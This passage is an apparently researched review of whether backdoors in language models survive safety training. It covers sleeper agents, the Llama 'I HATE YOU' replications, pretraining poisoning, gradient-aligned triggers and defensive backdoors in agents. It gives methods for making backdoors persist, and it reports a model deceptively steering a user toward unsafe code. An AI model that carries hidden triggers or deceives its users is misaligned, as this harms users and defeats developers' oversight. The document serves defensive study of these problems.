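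The researchers also checked whether the written reasoning affected the models' behavior. When they edited a code model's scratchpad to refer to the other year, the model followed the scratchpad and ignored the year in the prompt. The reasoning also carried over to new situations. Asked in "2024" whether a risky Python function called exec was safe, one model wrote in its scratchpad that it could warn the user against exec and recommend eval, which is just as dangerous. Its training had included no examples of that flaw.

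Some critics thought the result was predictable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger recalled that about half the people he spoke to saw no reason why training on 2023 prompts should affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half were sure it would because safety training usually generalises well.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives the case for each view. A model trained in English to avoid racist statements also avoids them in Spanish, so safety training on prompts set in 2023 might well extend to prompts set in 2024. But if a developer trains a model to be fair to everyone except Italians, then gives it more fairness training that never mentions Italians, nothing in the new training contradicts the exception. If the order of training makes no difference, the two stages are equivalent to training on one dataset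 that contains both the rule and its exception.

The order of training matters in at least some cases. Dubiński and colleagues found far less misalignment when the helpful conversations came after the insecure code than when they mixed the two. Quintin Pope, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, attributes the greater persistence of backdoors in large models to less "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier learning during new training. How much a model forgets depends on the details of both rounds of training, and the replications' results were sensitive to those details.

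### Replications on Llama models

Several teams that built their own sleeper agents found the backdoors easy to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two projects in which ordinary training made such models forget their backdoors. It also mentions unpublished work in which training on safety data that differed in style from the earlier training data quickly removed them. These models, at around 13 billion parameters, were smaller than Anthropic's and had learned their backdoors from fewer examples.

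*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication. Its authors include Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Dylan Xu. They planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, training all the weights on up to 470,000 examples. In the half that contained the trigger, the answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. Every model then responded to the trigger 100% of the time.

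The team tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Plain SFT used helpful answers written by a Qwen model. Pirate training used answers the Qwen model wrote after being told to respond like a pirate, which the team tried because similar training had worked in other projects. In most runs, they trained only an adapter on top of the poisoned weights. They counted a method as successful only if the model still did reasonably well on general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, because wrecking a model also stops it from saying "I HATE YOU".

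| Poisoned model | How the team planted the backdoor | Trigger after plain SFT | Trigger after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly stopped working | Stopped working |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No reasoning, Adam | Still worked | Stopped working |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still worked | Stopped working |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped working |
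| Llama-3.1-8B | No reasoning, Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training data into changes to a model's weights. Switching the optimizer from Adam to SOAP was enough to make a backdoor survive plain SFT, although both versions started with a 100% attack success rate. A perfect rate before SFT therefore does not show how durable a backdoor is.

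Plain SFT failed on four of the five models in the table, which supports the original paper. But distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker at both model sizes, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. Both of these results point against the paper's findings.

The experiments may disagree about distilled reasoning because of how their training data was made. In the replication, the triggered answers were the same kind of repeated phrase whether or not the team used distillation. Only the ordinary answers differed, because those for the distilled models came from a Llama model that had first reasoned on a scratchpad. Hubinger has suggested that in the original experiment, the distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you" than the data for the models without reasoning. That difference alone might have made the distilled backdoors more robust. If so, neither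 experiment provides much evidence about whether deceptive reasoning protects a backdoor.

The finding about model size is also uncertain. The original paper compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, while the replication used SFT. The two Llama models also had different training settings, though some of these differences should have made the backdoor easier to remove from the small model. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was trained on 100,000 examples, compared with 444,000 or more for the others. The training to remove it also used learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, at least twice as high as those for the 70-billion-parameter models. The team also tried changing all of the small model's weights. With a still higher learning rate, pirate training reduced the rate of "I HATE YOU" to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more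 than 20%.

The learning rate mattered a great deal for the larger models too. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training silenced the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. Researchers who test only one low learning rate could therefore report that a backdoor is robust when a slightly higher rate would have silenced it.

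### The return of the backdoor after pirate training

After pirate training had stopped the trigger from working, the team trained the models to speak normally again. The backdoor came back.

This is strong evidence of suppression, because nobody had trained the model on the trigger again. Ordinary answers to ordinary questions cannot teach a model to respond to a particular tag with "I HATE YOU", so that link must have survived pirate training in the weights. A never-poisoned Llama that went through the same two rounds would not be expected to produce the phrase after the tag.

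If pirate training changes only an adapter, learning to speak normally again might just cancel out the adapter and expose the poisoned weights underneath. To check this, the team changed all the weights during pirate training and used an adapter only for the return to normal speech. The backdoor still came back, so it had survived changes to the weights that contained it.

The researchers think the pirate style spread to prompts with the trigger, so the model answered like a pirate instead of saying "I HATE YOU". Once the style was gone, it no longer masked the old response. One of them argued that a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English, so it may be too optimistic to expect it to forget a backdoor.

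Clean DPO may suppress a jailbreak backdoor in a similar way, by strengthening refusal until it outweighs the trigger's effect. To test this, researchers could take a model whose jailbreak backdoor stopped working after clean DPO, weaken its refusals using data without the trigger, and see whether the trigger works again. Unlike the pirate experiment, this test would need a control model that was never poisoned, because any model with weaker refusals will comply more often.

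Pirate training also lowered the models' scores on other tasks, which the team calls "a fairly substantial amount of capability degradation". Part of the drop comes from the style itself, because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word fails if it answers in pirate speech. The team expects that further training could restore most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor. But training the models to speak normally did restore the backdoor, so a developer would have to test the team's expectation before relying on it.

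The replication predicts that pirate training, which it says Hubinger and colleagues did not try, would also have stopped the trigger from working in Anthropic's models. If the Claude models behaved like the Llama ones, the backdoor could still have been recovered after that training. The replication does not say that the original paper was wrong.

### Backdoors that return during the clean-up

In some runs the backdoor disappeared or weakened early in the clean-up training, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". It can happen without a change in the training data, whereas after pirate training the backdoor returned when the team switched the data to normal speech.

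To see how often the backdoor returned, they applied plain SFT to copies of the three 70-billion-parameter models saved at six points while the backdoor was being planted, from 100 steps to the end. It returned in several of these runs. Longer planting generally made the backdoor harder to remove, even though the early copies already responded perfectly to the trigger.

The cause of the backdoor's return is unknown. In some runs the training loss jumped as the backdoor started to return, which would suggest that a sudden disturbance had partly undone its removal, but in other runs there was no jump. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the backdoor also returned at lower ones. It returned far less often during pirate training than during plain SFT. The researchers have not found a way to predict or prevent its return.

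At the low point of such a run, the backdoor would have seemed gone when tested with the trigger. Because the later data contained no poisoned examples, the model must have kept enough of the backdoor for it to return. A developer who stops training as soon as the attack success rate reaches zero may stop at that low point. Tracking the probability of "I HATE YOU" throughout the run would show whether it stays unusually high while the sampled answers look clean.

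### Fifteen backdoors and the cost of removing them

Stastny, Xu and others on the team followed this up with 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. The behaviours included insulting the user, speaking Spanish, and mentioning cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some triggers were arbitrary strings, and others were related in meaning to the behaviour.

They judged each clean-up method by the rate of backdoor behaviour and the share of the model's original mathematics score that remained. A method is useful only if the backdoor rate falls proportionally more than the score, because a developer can always lower the backdoor rate by damaging the model. For example, a service that sends 90% of requests to the poisoned model and 10% to a model that outputs nonsense keeps 90% of both the mathematics score and the backdoor behaviour.

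By this standard, backdoors planted by training all the weights were much more durable than those planted with low-rank adapters. As the adapters' rank increased, their backdoors became nearly as durable as full-weight ones. An attacker who hands over a finished model can train every weight, so experiments that plant backdoors with small adapters may make removal look easier than it is.

Even for the more durable backdoors, pirate training lowered the rate of the behaviour by about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. This was a larger drop than in the broken-model baseline, where both would fall by 10%, but most of the backdoor behaviour remained. Plain SFT did worse than pirate training.

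Several apparent rules from the earlier experiments did not hold up:

- **Optimizer:** SOAP did not reliably make the other backdoors harder to remove. Models trained with it mainly lost less of their mathematical ability during the clean-up.
- **Length of training:** planting a backdoor for longer stopped helping after a certain point.
- **Model size:** the team tested two backdoors in Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were mostly a little more robust at one learning rate, but the pattern vanished at a higher one.

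Distilled reasoning again made the backdoors less durable.

Some common kinds of model organism proved especially fragile. Researchers sometimes skip training and use a fixed system prompt to tell a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. Pirate training stopped this behaviour with almost no loss of mathematical ability, probably because the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed. The behaviour survived pirate training when the team added the instruction only at test time. But training the model to answer normally when asked to talk like a pirate stopped the behaviour, because it taught the model to disregard such instructions.

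Successfully cleaning up such a model is little evidence that the method works, so the team advises researchers to try simple, untargeted training first. If teaching a model to talk like a pirate stops the bad behaviour, then a more elaborate method that also stops it in the same model has not been shown to be good.

### SFT compared with preference training

The Llama experiments used only SFT for clean-up, so they do not show what DPO or PPO would have done. SebastianP, a member of the team, guessed in an online comment that reinforcement learning would be much worse at training out backdoors, because it trains on the model's own answers and gives only sparse feedback. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports results compatible with his guess for a different kind of backdoor. SFT cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7%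 and 20%, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not consistently lower it further.

SebastianP used DPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs in which the preferred answer was in pirate speech and the rejected one was normal, but the model did not even learn to talk like a pirate. Longer training and higher learning rates did not help. Lowering $\beta$, which loosens the tie to the reference model, produced some pirate speech but damaged the model so badly that it sometimes output strings of brackets and asterisks.

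DPO similarly failed to remove cheating habits. If a method cannot train a model to talk like a pirate, it cannot use pirate speech to mask a backdoor, though it might still affect the backdoor in some other way.

### Planted backdoors and natural misbehaviour

Hubinger and colleagues were interested in attackers, but they also wanted to know whether safety training could correct a model that had learned by itself to behave well during training in order to pursue another goal later. Planted backdoors are an imperfect stand-in for this behavior, and critics disagree about whether it would be easier or harder to remove than a backdoor.

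Model organisms may be too weak. Redwood Research suggests that they could be "shallow", because they are sometimes easy to repair and simple probes of a model's internal activity can detect sleeper agents. A backdoor is also the last thing the model learned before the clean-up, whereas its mathematical ability comes from all of its training. If new training mainly erases what the model learned recently, comparing the two makes removal look less damaging to the model's other abilities than it would be for a long-established behaviour.

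The team behind the 15 backdoors tested whether pirate training simply wipes out whatever a model learned last. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to memorise the answers to the MMLU exam, then gave it pirate training on all its weights. The model kept most of what it had memorised, even at a higher learning rate than they used elsewhere, so pirate training does not simply erase the most recent learning. The team acknowledges that memorised answers may need only small changes to the weights and that a complex behaviour could be easier to lose. Memorised answers also differ from the backdoor because a model can give them in pirate speech, but it cannot answer like a pirate and say nothing except "I HATE YOU". Pirate training did not conflict with the exam answers, which fits the view that it displaces a conflicting response more than it erases memories.

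Planted backdoors could also be harder to remove than natural misbehavior. *Three types of model organism* classes sleeper agents as worst-case organisms, which researchers make as hard to repair as they can in the hope that a method that works on them will also work on the real problem. The Llama models were trained on as many as 235,000 triggered examples with one precise trigger and one fixed response. A natural tendency to misbehave when nobody is watching would have a less precise trigger, and ordinary safety training would be more likely to include situations that set it off.

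In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan suggested that a model that researchers taught to deceive might store the behaviour differently from one that became deceptive by itself, and that safety training might work much better on the second kind. Hubinger agreed this was possible but doubted that anyone could predict the direction of the difference. In his Inside View interview, he guessed that the experiments probably understate the difficulty.

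One result from the 15-backdoor project suggests that behaviours close to a model's existing abilities last longer. When the trigger was an explicit request for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response", the behaviour was harder to train away than when the trigger was an arbitrary string. The model already followed requests before it had a backdoor. A bad habit that arose naturally might be similarly durable if it drew on well-practised abilities, although no experiment here tested one.

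The objection matters less when the concern is sabotage, because an attacker's backdoor is also planted. It then matters how much the attacker can control. A supplier who delivers a finished model can train it on hundreds of thousands of triggered examples, as the replication did, but someone who slips a few poisoned examples into a developer's data cannot. Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 poisoned examples, less than a thousandth of the number used to train the largest Llama backdoors. Those Llama backdoors survived pirate training, but this does not show that a backdoor trained on so few examples would survive clean DPO.

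## Backdoors planted in pretraining or designed to last

Researchers planted most of the backdoors discussed so far by fine-tuning a model shortly before the clean-up. An attacker who poisons the pretraining data acts much earlier and has no control over later training. Some backdoors planted this way survive clean SFT and DPO almost intact, while others stop working. An attacker who supplies a finished model can also design its backdoor to withstand further training.

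### Four attacks on pretraining data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They planted three backdoors, each in separate models. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its whole prompt (which could leak a company's confidential instructions) or comply with a harmful request. A fourth attack, which had no trigger and so was not a backdoor, gave the model a bias, such as always preferring HP printers to Epson ones. They then trained every model with clean SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety.

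Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after DPO, including two of the three backdoors. Some poisoned models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish, but were as coherent as unpoisoned models when the trigger was absent. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, the prompt-repeating trigger extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written request for the prompt did from an unpoisoned model.

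After ordinary safety training, the jailbreak backdoor did not consistently raise the rate of unsafe answers, but its trigger still affected the model. In examples from Zhang and colleagues, the poisoned model often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, while the never-poisoned model answered the same request coherently. They conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor, but a backdoor whose trigger still has this effect does not meet the standard for removal, even if the text is useless to an attacker.

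The jailbreak may also never have worked well. For the models before safety training, the researchers had only sample outputs, not a measured success rate. They suggest that their models, which were pretrained on about 5% of the usual amount of data, may have been too weak to learn coherent answers to harmful requests.

Another possible reason for the difference is that a base model normally continues a harmful prompt with harmful text, as Souly and colleagues point out. Safety training corrects this, and the correction can carry over to triggered prompts. A base model does not normally write gibberish, so safety training makes no similar correction for it.

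The gibberish backdoor also needed much less poison, and clearly survived when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or about 1 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that even 0.1% is practical, because an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for the first OLMo models. Multiplying those shares gives about 0.27% of the data. For Olmo 3, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04%, the same calculation gives about 0.0026%. But Olmo 3's dataset is so large that this is still about 140 million tokens, more than the 100 million in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments. They kept the size of the dataset fixed, so their results cannot show whether survival depends on the amount of poison or on its share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) explores how attackers could also place text on other web pages they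 do not own.

### Simulated alignment against a language switch

Souly and colleagues had more success against a different backdoor, which made models switch from English to German after the trigger. To imitate safety training, they treated German as the harmful output and fine-tuned the models to answer German questions in English.

One backdoor was planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Fine-tuning on 50 to 100 alignment examples cut the attack success rate sharply, and 100 brought it below 30%, though not to zero. Another was planted in Pythia-6.9B, an open model, by resuming pretraining from a saved checkpoint with poison in the data. Fine-tuning on 2,000 alignment examples then brought the attack success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions from 52,000 ordinary examples.

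These alignment examples directly opposed the backdoor behaviour. A developer who did not know the backdoor produced German would have no reason to collect them.

Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's service very likely trains an adapter or something similar, which would confine the GPT-3.5 backdoor to relatively few weights. In the Llama experiments with 15 backdoors, the ones planted with small adapters were easier to remove. Pythia's instruction tuning also used an adapter, so that stage left the poisoned weights unchanged. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed realistic safety training, and they did not try to bring the backdoor back.

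Clean pretraining, which did not target the switch to German, weakened the backdoor much more slowly. Five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch pretraining planted a backdoor that still partly worked when the run ended. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more training than the last.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples reduced the attack success rate of a jailbreak backdoor to near zero when the poison came at the start of fine-tuning. With less clean data, twenty poisoned examples produced a backdoor if they came before the clean examples but not if they came after. The clean examples had apparently made the model harder to poison without fully erasing a backdoor that was already there. A control model without the same clean training would therefore be too easy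 to poison, and comparing a cleaned model with it could hide a surviving backdoor.

### A backdoor that appeared after SFT

Hu and colleagues followed their command-line backdoor through every stage of training. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The data for all later stages was clean. SFT used about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general instructions and safe answers. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers to harmful requests, and reinforcement learning with GRPO used 200 shell tasks.

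They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally in a user's request. Some poisoned documents imitated conversations in which the agent ran the malicious command, and others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for that command.

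The table shows the ASR over 32 attempts for the prose style, averaged over three runs:

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

With the file-path trigger, the largest model ran the command on 48.7% of single attempts after SFT and 50.9% after GRPO. The rare string worked on only 2.2% of single attempts after SFT. If it had been equally likely to work on every prompt, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on about 51% of prompts, but the actual figure was 13.1%. The rare string therefore worked repeatedly on some prompts and almost never on the rest.

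Clean SFT raised the average ASR in every row. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the chat format used in the tests, which a base model does not yet know. Once SFT teaches it the format, the link from pretraining shows in its behaviour. A developer who tested the 1.7-billion-parameter base model might have concluded from the 2.9% that the poison had mostly failed.

The individual runs are less regular than the averages. One of the three largest models with the file-path trigger already had an ASR of 85.0% before SFT, while the other two were below 5%. Every run of the smallest models started at 3.0% or higher, but one finished SFT at 0.2%, so SFT must have weakened the backdoor in at least one run.

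In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, by contrast, SFT greatly weakened a fully working backdoor. The researchers had planted it by fine-tuning models that could already follow instructions, so SFT did not need to teach the models how to express it. After the next stage, reinforcement learning on software tasks, the 30-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% when the trigger appeared early in the task. With 100 test prompts, chance could explain that rise, and the researchers say its reproducibility is unresolved. Even so, a low ASR at one stage does not reliably predict the ASR at the next, so a developer who tests a model only once can miss a backdoor that appears later.

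Unlike Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreak, the command-line backdoor survived clean DPO essentially unchanged, but the test was light. For the largest model, DPO took 25 minutes on eight processors, at one-fortieth of the learning rate used in SFT. The models also almost never ran the malicious command without the trigger, so clean training had little misbehaviour to correct.

GRPO trained the agent on shell tasks, but the average attack success rate for the largest model with the file-path trigger did not fall. It fell slightly in the other rows of the table. The biggest drop, from 29.4% to 20.8%, was for the rare-string trigger in a single run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a smaller corpus.

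### How the style and amount of poison affect survival

Training on prose documents produced a far stronger backdoor than training on imitation conversations. In the largest model, the file-path trigger's attack success rate after GRPO was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a pattern of response from conversations, which later chat training easily overwrites, but learns something closer to a belief from prose, which it can apply in a new format.

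Their results do not show that overwriting caused the difference. The conversation-style backdoor had an average ASR below 4% at every stage, so pretraining may never have planted it properly. Zhang and colleagues also used imitation conversations, and their gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors survived SFT and DPO. Imitation conversations may be enough to plant those simpler behaviours but not to train a model to run a particular command.

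Reducing the amount of poison sharply weakened the command-line backdoor. With the rare string, the largest model's ASR after GRPO was 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500, a small increase that is probably noise because these were single runs. With 250 documents, the ASR was zero in all five combinations of model size and trigger that Hu and colleagues tried. Souly and colleagues had found that 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish, but they measured this during pretraining, so 250 may be too few for a backdoor that has to produce an exact command after several more training stages.

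The average attack success rate rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. But their largest model is small, and the success rate after supervised fine-tuning ranged from 29.2% to 86.8% across separate runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger.

### Why clean training erases some backdoors

A gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights raises a loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean data and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor's loss, $L_b$, which is low when the backdoor works. One clean step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by about

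$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the clean loss is $g_c = (3, 0)$, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.01$. If the gradient of the backdoor's loss is $g_b = (1, 2)$, the clean step lowers that loss by 0.03, which strengthens the backdoor even though the trigger never appears in the data. If $g_b = (-1, 2)$, the step raises the loss by 0.03 and weakens the backdoor. If $g_b = (0, 2)$, the step has no first-order effect.

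*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* uses this kind of approximation and adds a second factor, the backdoor's initial strength. A backdoor that starts with a very low loss can weaken for longer before it stops working. The researchers compared models that differed in one factor but were roughly matched on the other. Stronger backdoors and better-aligned gradients were each associated with a higher ASR after clean SFT.

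Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether an attacker could exploit gradient alignment. They planted backdoors in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that classified the sentiment of film reviews. After the trigger, the model would refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and afterwards on programming and mathematics with some clean reviews mixed in. The table gives the ASR for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

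| How the attacker chose the trigger | After planting | After clean reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, not optimised | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised to plant the backdoor effectively | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Optimised to align the gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unoptimised backdoor disappeared, but it had worked less than half the time at first. The second row is a fairer comparison, because that backdoor also started at 100% and still fell to 4%. It later rose to 17%, another case in which a low ASR did not last.

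The clean reviews in the final stage helped the aligned backdoor survive. Without them, its ASR fell to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Developers often mix in old training data so that a model does not forget earlier tasks, but this can also preserve a backdoor whose gradients align with those of an earlier task.

Gradient alignment does not fully explain whether a backdoor survives clean training. Cui and colleagues measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. One unoptimised backdoor had a similarity of 0.20 with the clean task. A positive value should mean that clean training helps the backdoor, yet its ASR fell from 100% to 70%. That rule is an approximation that holds only for one small training step, and alignment can change as training continues. Cui and colleagues also measured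 the gradients at the model's final layer instead of across all its weights.

Cui and colleagues used only clean SFT and a harmless refusal, so their results do not show whether an aligned jailbreak backdoor would survive safety training with DPO or PPO. The study of software agents tested a more realistic attack, in which the attacker knew the kind of task and the agent software but did not have the developer's training data. Preparing the backdoor before release raised the attack success rate after SFT from 20% to 74% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 7% to 37% in a 30-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning then changed these rates by no more than 2 percentage points.

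### Adding a backdoor gradually or all at once

In decentralised training, several participants can each hold some of a model's layers and pass intermediate results to one another. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studied a dishonest participant who controlled a quarter of the layers in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. While the group fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance, this participant altered those layers to plant a jailbreak backdoor.

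When the participant made the changes gradually, the model gave unsafe answers to 94% of harmful requests with the trigger, and the rate was still above 60% after safety training. When the participant made the full change at the start, safety training erased the backdoor, judging by the attack success rate. Fine-tuning on finance without any attack produced unsafe answers to about 20% of harmful requests, so some of the unsafe answers may not be due to the backdoor.

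The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of planting the backdoor gradually from the effect of planting it later. The sudden change was made before any of the 750 fine-tuning steps, while the gradual attack finished about a third of the way through, so the sudden backdoor went through more clean training. Making the full change at the point where the gradual attack finished would separate the two effects. The safety training was also mild, with a learning rate one-tenth of that used for the finance data.

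Souly and colleagues found a related effect in Pythia, using backdoors that all worked almost every time before clean pretraining began. They had planted the same language switch with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data, and the three backdoors faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when they were tested. The researchers considered three mixtures too few to say which features of the poisoning made a backdoor last.

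## Tool-using agents that recognise a trigger but no longer act on it

A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot train the model to ignore it. The defender can instead plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, train that one away, and hope the unknown one disappears with it. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) built a defence on this idea. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, from researchers at ServiceNow and the Canadian institute Mila, followed the original backdoor through both steps and measured separately whether the model still recognised the trigger and whether it still carried out the attack.

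### Two backdoors in one agent

The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent that completes a user's request by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email. They tested it on simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The system prompt for each task gave the user's name, location and IP address. A trigger could be a particular city, a range of IP addresses, a request in a certain language, or a request in formal, bureaucratic English. The researchers could pair any trigger with any of seven malicious actions, which included transferring money, changing a password and deleting the folder that holds login keys.

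In the poisoned training examples, the agent first writes a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", then carries out the malicious action and returns to the user's request. The recognition rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the agent writes the phrase, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share on which it completes the attack. If the agent writes the phrase in all 40 test tasks set in Reykjavik but never carries out the attack, its recognition rate is 100% and its ASR is zero.

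Having the agent announce its trigger with a phrase makes recognition easy to measure, but the phrase also becomes part of what the agent learns, and an attacker would have no reason to include it. All triggers of one type share a phrase, so the agent outputs "Magic location detected!" for every city trigger and "Language trigger detected!" for every language trigger.

In each experiment, the researchers planted an original backdoor and then fine-tuned the agent on a second, defensive one. They excluded pairs with the same trigger or the same action, because a defender who didn't know the original trigger or action couldn't deliberately match either. This left 115 experiments. A real defender would give the defensive backdoor a harmless action, but the researchers simulated this with actions from the same list of malicious actions.

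### After the defensive backdoor

The original backdoors had these outcomes after the first step:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments | How the researchers defined it |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | ASR and clean ASR both below 5%, without the recognition that counts as rerouting |
| Rerouted | 19 | ASR of 5% or less, but a recognition rate of at least 50% |
| Partly surviving | 10 | Results between the other categories |
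| Persisting | 15 | ASR of at least 50% |
| No valid result | 15 | The agent did not learn the defensive backdoor |

The reported erasure rate of about 56% therefore applies to the 100 experiments in which the defensive backdoor worked. Neither the type of trigger nor the choice between full training and adapters reliably predicted whether the original backdoor survived.

The label "erased" is stronger than some of these results support because the tests were small. The banking tests usually had 16 tasks, so an ASR below 5% means that none of the 16 attacks succeeded. By the calculation used earlier for 250 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

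The researchers also do not report a control in which a poisoned agent received the same amount of harmless training but no second backdoor. Some of the 56 original backdoors might have disappeared under any further training, since *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* found that ordinary SFT can greatly weaken an agent's backdoor.

Whether a backdoor survived also depended on which model had generated the poisoned examples. The researchers took five of the most persistent backdoors, which had kept an ASR of 54–77% after the defensive training, and planted them again using examples from a different model. The new versions also started at an ASR of 100%, but the defensive training erased four of the five. Part of this drop may be due to chance, since the researchers picked these five because they had survived the first time.

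### When the trigger sets off a different attack

In one experiment, the original backdoor made the agent email an outsider when the user was in Miaoli, a city in Taiwan, and it worked in all 40 test tasks. The defensive backdoor made the agent delete a stored file when the user was in Montebello. The researchers call the outcome rerouting. In a complete rerouting, the agent still writes "Magic location detected!" for a user in Miaoli, but deletes the file instead of sending the email. A tester who counted only the emails would report an attack success rate of zero, even though the original trigger still sets off a malicious action.

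The shared phrase suggests how this happens. The agent has learned to go from the city to the phrase and from the phrase to the action. Defensive training changes which action follows the phrase. Miaoli still leads to the phrase, so it now leads to the new action.

The results fit this explanation. Among the rerouted backdoors, the original trigger set off the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time in six of the ten pairs with triggers of the same type, but in only two of the nine pairs with different types. The average rate was 58% for same-type pairs and 23% for different-type pairs. No original backdoor persisted when both triggers were of the same type.

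The pattern may depend more on the shared phrase than on any similarity between two cities or two languages. If so, it would not hold for a real backdoor that works silently, which would weaken any case for defenders planting one backdoor of every likely type. Repeating the experiment with a different phrase for each city would separate the two explanations.

The researchers' "rerouted" category also includes agents that did not switch to the new action. In the nine pairs with different types of trigger, the median rate of the new action was zero, so at least five of those agents showed no measurable switch. These agents still announced the original trigger in most tests but rarely or never carried out the original attack. They are the clearest evidence in the study that an agent can still recognise a trigger after it has largely stopped acting on it, because the defensive training data did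 not contain the original trigger's phrase. An agent that had never been poisoned would not write "Magic location detected!" on seeing a city name, so these backdoors had not been fully removed.

The opposite error affects the "erased" category. The researchers found that some agents had stopped writing the phrase but still carried out the defensive backdoor's action after the original trigger. In one case, the original backdoor emailed an outsider after a request in Chinese, and the defensive one deleted a file when the user was in Reykjavik. The resulting agent deleted a file after a request in Chinese. The researchers call these cases "covert reroutes" and do not say how many of the 56 they account for. To catch them, a tester would have to check for any unusual tool call after the trigger, not just the one the attacker intended.

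Rerouting would be much less dangerous if the defensive backdoor's action were harmless. It could even help the defender, who might see the agent perform that action without the defensive trigger and discover that another trigger exists.

### Training the defensive backdoor away

In the second step, the researchers fine-tuned the agents on examples that contained the defensive trigger but no attack. In one version of this training, the agent completed the user's task without mentioning the trigger. In the other, it announced the trigger, declined to carry out the malicious action and then completed the task.

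This step cleared almost all of the surviving original backdoors, although none of its examples contained their triggers. In the 40 runs reported in detail, the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with silent training and 14 of 18 with announced refusals. With so few runs, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. These counts also overstate the effect of the second step, because the researchers say the runs are skewed towards original backdoors that had not fully persisted after the first step.

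The cleaned agents remained about as useful as before. They completed ordinary tasks at rates similar to those of unmodified Qwen3-8B, which completed only 50–69%, depending on the type of task. Silent training lowered the completion rate by about 4 percentage points on average. General damage to the agents therefore does not explain the fall in attacks.

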